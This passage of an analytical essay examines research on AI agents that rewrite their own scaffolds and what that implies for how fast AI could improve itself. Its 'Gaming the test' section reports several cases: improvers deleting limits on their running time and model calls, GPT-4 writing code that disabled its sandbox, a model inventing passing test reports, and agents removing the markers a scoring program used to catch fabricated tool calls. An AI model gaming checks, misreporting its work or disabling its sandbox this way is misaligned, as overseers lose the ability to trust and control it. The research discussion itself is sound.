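Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver that GPT-4 had rewritten over four rounds on five other tasks. It beat the original on all of them, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on an allocation problem to 54 points on a logic problem. This shows that the system got better at improving programs, at least short ones with a clear score. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at improving other programs without getting better at improving itself.

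### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and kept an archive of versions in imitation of evolution.

The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a shell and an editor that could only overwrite whole files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 read the log of a task the chosen agent had failed and suggested one general improvement, which the agent then programmed into its own scaffold. The new agent attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and 200 in all if it was among the best. A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

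The program chose parents at random, with chances in proportion to a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solved only 20% and has no children gets almost the same, 0.047. Weak agents therefore get a chance to lead somewhere, and the line that led to the best agent did include two changes that lowered the score.

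The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. One important change was an editor that, like Claude Code's, replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Another was to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best result, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

Zhang and colleagues also put other models into the evolved scaffolds. In the table, each test has its own scaffold, evolved on that test.

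| Test | Model | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the scaffold evolved on Polyglot added only about one point for either Claude model. Most of its changes therefore probably addressed weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

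### How much did self-modification add?

To test whether the agents had become better at improving themselves, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop again with the first agent making every change. They also tried it without an archive, so only the latest working agent could be a parent, and with the best agent so far always as the parent. The Polyglot scores here cover only the tasks used in the search, where the first agent scored 14%.

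| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

The evolved agents seem to have been better at modifying agents. They produced fewer broken child agents, and the final score was higher.

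These figures allow a rough estimate of *k*. If changes arrive steadily and each sets off a chain of further improvements, the total gain is 1/(1 − *k*) times what it would be without the chains. On SWE-bench, the gain was 30 points with self-modification and 19 points without, so

1 / (1 − k) = 30 / 19, which gives k ≈ 0.37

On Polyglot, the gains were 24 and 14 points, and *k* is about 0.42, well below the threshold of 1. Each improvement would then lead to another about two fifths as large.

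The estimate may be too high, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed improver, which cost about $10,000, and the extra spending may explain part of the full system's lead. The estimate could also be too low, because 80 rounds may not be enough to show the full effect of improvements building on each other. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot varied little, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the estimate also depends on the comparison run, and percentage points on a test are a poor measure of the ability to improve an agent.

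People also wrote much of what made the loop work. When the best agent was always chosen as the parent, the agents still modified themselves, but they scored less than a point higher on SWE-bench than the system with a fixed improver and a full archive. The agents could not change the rule for choosing parents or the instructions that told o1 how to diagnose a failure. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue more generally that self-improving agents mostly depend on fixed loops designed by people, and that this limits how much the agents can improve.

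One of those rules assumes that an agent with a high score will have good descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by how its whole line of descendants performs. This is closer to measuring whether the agent is good at improving.

### Automated scaffold search in 2026

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, took the fixed-improver route with a much stronger improver. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, writes new scaffolds for a given model and can open the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. Neither Claude Code nor any model's weights change. The gains were modest where Lee and colleagues had a good rival to compare with:

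- On nine new sets of texts to classify, the best scaffold averaged 73.1%. ACE, the system that keeps a list of lessons, averaged 70.2%, and the model with no examples 67.0%.
- On 200 new olympiad-level mathematics problems, a scaffold that picks solved problems to show the model raised the average of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. Ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%.
- On Terminal-Bench 2, the new scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two hand-written scaffolds it started from. The search had used the same 89 tasks, and the difference is only one or two of them.

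Meta-Harness improves scaffolds for their tasks, but it doesn't get better at making them. Still, one of its experiments shows how much an improver's results can depend on its own scaffold. When Claude Code could see only the code and scores of earlier attempts, its best scaffold reached 41.3% on the classification tasks used in the search, compared with 56.7% when it could also see the full logs. Lee and colleagues made that change themselves, but a system that could find such changes on its own might have a substantial *k*.

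In Self-Harness, the model works on its own scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, ran a fixed model on a set of tasks, grouped its failures by cause, and had the same model, inside its current scaffold, propose several small edits. An edit survived only if it raised the score on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

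| Model | Tasks whose failures the model studied | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% to 50.0% | 40.5% to 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% to 36.0% | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |

The "other" tasks were not truly unseen, because they helped decide which edits to keep. That may be why MiniMax gained three times as many points on them as on the tasks it had studied, since an edit that scores well by chance on a small set of tasks is more likely to be kept. Even so, Qwen, a fairly small model, improved its scaffold, whereas GPT-3.5 had made its scaffold worse in 2023. The rule against harmful edits probably helped.

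It is less clear whether the models got better at proposing edits. The surviving edits made MiniMax create its output files earlier and stopped Qwen from repeating failed commands. Habits like these could help with almost any work, including editing a scaffold, but the scores compare only the first and last scaffolds on ordinary tasks.

Later systems let the model change more. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and other models with fixed weights can rewrite an agent's entire source code, including its tools and system prompt, while a fixed program underneath calls the model and runs its commands. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) also trains the model's weights while the model edits its scaffold. Its 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification without help from a stronger model. *Harnesses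 That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites several more systems from the same year, including one for robots.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its agents' task and the work of changing an agent are both programming, so practice at one helps with the other. Getting better at writing poems, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

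*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides one program, called a hyperagent, into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. After 100 rounds, the best agents predicted conference acceptance with 71% accuracy on new papers, compared with 63% for a reviewer program written by people. When the meta agent could not change, the typical run made no progress on this task.

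They also directly measured the ability to improve by freezing a meta agent, giving it 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and recording how far the best one's test score rose above the starting score. The task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, was new to the system. Some of the meta agents had evolved in earlier runs on reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. The table gives the median of five runs.

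| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is the best evidence so far that a system with a fixed model can get better at improving. Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had never worked on grading. In earlier runs, it had built a program to compare scores across rounds and a memory to store lessons, such as a note that one change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers. Agents carried over from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing, even with a version that Zhang and colleagues had adapted by hand to the earlier tasks.

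The 63 points exaggerate the difference, though. The starting agent scored zero because it never gave its answers in the required format, so a large part of the gain may have come from fixing that. A meta agent that tracks its results is more likely to notice such a fault. Noticing it is a real skill, but fixing it can produce a gain this large only once.

Zhang and colleagues then let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds. Hyperagents from earlier runs reached 64%, and hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evolved meta agents had already reached 63% in 50 rounds while frozen, so quadrupling the rounds and letting them rewrite themselves added one point.

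The test still had room for higher scores, since a grader designed by people scored 67% and a hyperagent that started from that grader reached 70%. The limit may lie in the fixed model or in the search. Either way, *k* seems to have been high at the beginning, when the system was learning to keep records and check its output, and close to zero later. Yudkowsky imagined the same pattern for a firm like Engelbart's. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

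### Gaming the test

A system that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that raise the score by cheating. This problem appeared in 2023 with the Self-Taught Optimizer. Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on running time and model calls into the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the score, which the improver could not rewrite. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that switched off its sandbox.

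Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a clearer case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. For example, it would write a command to run tests, then invent a report that they had all passed. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. The agents' scaffold recorded real tool calls with special markers, and a hidden program gave a low score when those markers appeared in the model's own text. One line of agents improved legitimately and reached 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes, by removing the markers despite instructions not to. The model could still invent tool calls, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could read the scoring code.

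Cheating distorts estimates of *k* as well as scores. An agent that has removed the markers looks much improved but is no better at making the next change. *RRSI* (2026) notes that newer programs that rewrite scaffolds and keep whatever raises a benchmark score share the risks of earlier self-improving agents. In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 saw the tests used to grade each solution when it suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the evolved code by hand and found no answers copied into it.

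### AlphaEvolve

Nearly all the systems described so far improve only a scaffold and leave the model inside it unchanged. But the output of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which is also a scaffold, has changed how Google trains its models.

AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on other programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores results. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system keeps the best correct programs as material for the next proposals. One of the programs Google gave it splits up large matrix multiplications, a basic operation in training Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made this operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

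The two figures differ so much because the operation is a small part of training. Making it 23% faster saves about 19% of its time, so if that reduced total training time by 1%, the operation took up only about 5% of training. Yudkowsky made the same kind of calculation about Engelbart's word processor.

AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this loop includes training new weights. A scaffold around fixed models found a change that makes their successors cheaper to train, and the successors can then propose the next changes. But a 1% saving adds very little ability. If engineers would otherwise double training efficiency every year, it is worth about five days of their progress. Each round also takes months, because the next model has to be trained.

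People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research and spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Faster matrix multiplication is an easier target because a computer can check the answer and measure the time taken.

But the saving lasts longer than most scaffold gains. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot barely helped a different model, while a faster way of multiplying matrices speeds up training for any later model that uses the same operation on the same kind of chip.

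## What do scaffold gains imply for how fast AI could improve itself?

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, but it can't benefit from that speedup until Google has trained a new model. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold can use the new version the same day. This suggests that scaffolds could make self-improvement very fast, since small weekly gains can add up to more than large gains twice a year.

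Suppose that better scaffolds make an agent 5% more productive every week, while a newly trained model doubles its productivity every 26 weeks. Both figures are invented. After 26 weeks, the scaffold gains have multiplied productivity by 1.05²⁶, or about 3.6, and retraining has multiplied it by 2.

Now suppose that no scaffold can make a given model more than 1.5 times as productive. The weekly gains then stop in the ninth week, when productivity reaches this ceiling.

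| Weeks | Scaffold gains, no ceiling | Scaffold gains, ceiling of 1.5 | Retraining every 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 26 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 52 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 104 | 160 | 1.5 | 16 |

In the column with a ceiling, the scaffold is ahead only until the first new model arrives. The agents that gained only one point when researchers quadrupled their rounds of self-rewriting fit this column better.

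Developers improve both the model and the scaffold. If each new model allows a 50% gain from its scaffold, and the old scaffold gains don't carry over, the total after two years is 16 × 1.5 = 24. The scaffold raises productivity at every point, but retraining still sets the rate of growth.

A scaffold can change that rate if it speeds up the research behind the next model. If the 26 weeks consist of 13 weeks of research and a 13-week training run, doing the research 1.5 times as fast would shorten the cycle to just under 22 weeks. Even instant research would only halve the cycle, because the training run would still take 13 weeks.

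### How short can a round get?

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time. This can be seconds for redesigning a scaffold, months for improving pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), and decades for replacing the machines that print chips. If each round takes time *T* and multiplies ability by *g*, ability doubles in

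D = T / log₂(g)

In the invented example, that is 14 weeks for the scaffold and 26 weeks for retraining, for as long as the gains last.

The paper also works out when ability could, in theory, grow without limit in a finite time. Two conditions must both hold. The rounds must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit in that time. For example, rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. The gains from those rounds must also add up to more than any fixed amount.

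Scaffolds can be changed quickly, but the gains are limited. The paper predicts, without proving it, that an agent that kept redesigning its scaffold while its underlying model stayed the same would improve somewhat and then stop, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. New models leave more room for improvement, but each training run takes some minimum time. It is therefore plausible, according to the paper, that progress would speed up while the rounds of improvement get shorter, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

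*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another variable, how well improvements carry over into successor systems. Scaffold gains can carry over poorly. For example, the scaffold that o3-mini evolved on Polyglot raised Claude's score by only about a point. According to the paper, a loop can also pass the self-amplifying threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even if the loop hasn't passed it.

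### How much does retraining slow things down?

The research group Forethought studied the time needed to train new models in a self-described rough note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought assumes that AI already does all AI research, and asks whether better software alone could then keep accelerating progress.

Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. Retraining adds one more doubling, because developers must halve the length of a training run to keep up with research that goes twice as fast. They can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train faster instead of to train a better model. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration take about 20% longer.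 If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining makes it two, which is a much bigger delay.

In a separate spreadsheet model, retraining causes a longer delay. The model starts with 100-day training runs and software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Ability goes to infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it, though Forethought expects some real limit to intervene first. The delay is longer because the model's training runs are still 100 days long when AI takes over AI research, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that developers have been shortening them all along. With 30-day runs, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long, compared with about three times as long with 100-day runs.

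The 5-month version is the relevant one for scaffolds, because Forethought says it suits gains that take effect at once, such as better prompting and tool use. But the spreadsheet gives these gains the same returns as better training algorithms, with no separate limit. The 5-month figure is therefore a conditional result rather than a forecast for scaffolds. It assumes that scaffolds can improve as far as training can, which is the point in dispute. Elsewhere in the note, Forethought says that it has not modelled such gains, and that large ones might allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

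### Is the whole loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or more chips. In their model, that happens if

(return to research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on ability) > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to triple every year, so the ratio is 1. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many tests into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition becomes

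1 × x × 6.5 > 1, which gives x > 0.15

In words, each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close this is using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any productivity benefit. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the effect per point is rising.

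The result is fragile. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, and the paper also lists a tenfold estimate for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold estimate in the formula, with everything else the same, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% is enough. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

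The formula has no separate term for scaffolds, which affects the 9% as well. Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet and has improved it since, so the gains the engineers reported came with improvements to both the model and the scaffold. If each accounted for a twofold gain (an invented split), each ECI point added only 4.4%. The scaffold's gain would still be real, but the formula would need another loop to include it.

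The closest thing to such a loop is a version of the model in which AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in elicitation, which means getting more out of a finished AI model. They warn that this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose a job takes 100 units of computation, and AI can improve only the part that uses 50. A tenfold improvement in that part cuts the total to 55. Eliminating that part entirely cuts the total to 50, and AI can't reduce it any further.

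They also cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but they are what one would expect if a fixed model in a scaffold finds the easy improvements and then gets stuck.

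### What do the laboratories' own records show?

Ramez Naam, who made the argument about Intel in 2010, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. METR's tests suggested that Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability, whereas OpenAI's models were that reliable only on research tasks of up to about 15 minutes. Naam admits that the tasks are different. He also points to an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none on its own.

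These records measure whole systems, so they can't show whether a failure came from the model or from its scaffold. The difference could matter a great deal. A system that succeeds at each task 86% of the time has a 22% chance of completing ten in a row. If a scaffold could catch half of the failures and retry each of those once, with the same chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would rise to 44%. If it caught all of them, the chance would rise to 82%. But if the model can't tell a good result from a bad one, no scaffold built around that model alone will catch many failures.

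Newer evidence is less favourable to Naam. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Critics replied that Anthropic had withheld much of the data from the public version of the report, and that its spending on compute had grown even faster than its models' abilities.

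METR's figures allow a very rough estimate of *k*, the multiplication factor. If AI alone raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, and had given no help before, then 1/(1 − *k*) = 1.8 and *k* is about 0.44. This estimate is well short of 1, and it covers everything AI does at Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of it comes from better scaffolds.

### Can one count the scaffold as mind and ignore human history?

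Arguing from scaffold gains to an intelligence explosion is difficult whether or not the scaffold counts as part of the AI's mind. If it does, then human tools are part of human minds by the same reasoning, and the slow pace of human progress is evidence about how fast AI could improve itself. If only the weights count, human progress is less relevant, but much of today's self-improvement is tool-building, as Engelbart's was. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) notes that researchers use "self-improvement" for training on a model's own output, which changes the weights, but also for a model revising its answers and for agents rewriting their code, neither of which does.

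Someone who counts the scaffold as part of the AI's mind can reply that human tools never took over much of the hidden work. In Yudkowsky's example, a perfect word processor saves a writer only 2 of the 100 hours a report takes. A scaffold can hand some of the remaining work to search code, or to another copy of the model that criticises a draft. If it could do half of those 98 hours of work ten times as fast, the report would take about 54 hours. On this view, human history shows what happens when tools do little of the thinking, and an AI's tools may do more of it.

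I think this is the best argument for treating scaffolds differently from Engelbart's tools. But the copy that criticises the draft has the same weights as the copy that wrote it, so it may miss the same mistakes, as the reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank did when it miscounted the days. People have also handed hidden work to editors, assistants and colleagues for centuries, so there is historical evidence about this too.

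Someone who counts only the weights as the mind can reply that building tools may still lead to a better mind. A coding agent can help write the program that trains its successor, whereas Engelbart's tools could not rebuild their users' brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, and an agent can reinvest through its tools as well as directly. But the better mind still has to wait for retraining. Although a scaffold can change in an afternoon, it is a mistake to expect the deep changes that new weights can make to come as quickly.

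### Limits on training compute

A government limit on how much computation developers may use for training would barely slow scaffold work, which needs little or no training. Monitoring could also miss this work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, but those two figures would not cover a scaffold that changes every day.

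How much a ban on new training runs would slow the agent depends again on the ceiling on scaffold gains. In the invented example with a ceiling of 1.5, the agent would be at 1.5 times its original productivity after two years under the ban, compared with 16 times from retraining alone. Without a ceiling, the ban would hardly slow it. A limit on all AI computation would also restrict scaffolds that work by using more computation per task, which a limit on training would not.

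A limit on training might also change what people work on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many algorithmic advances have helped mainly in very large training runs, perhaps because developers were planning such runs and looked for methods that suited them. They think that if compute stayed scarce, developers might find methods that make better use of small runs. By the same reasoning, a limit on training would probably lead engineers and their agents to work more on improving scaffolds.
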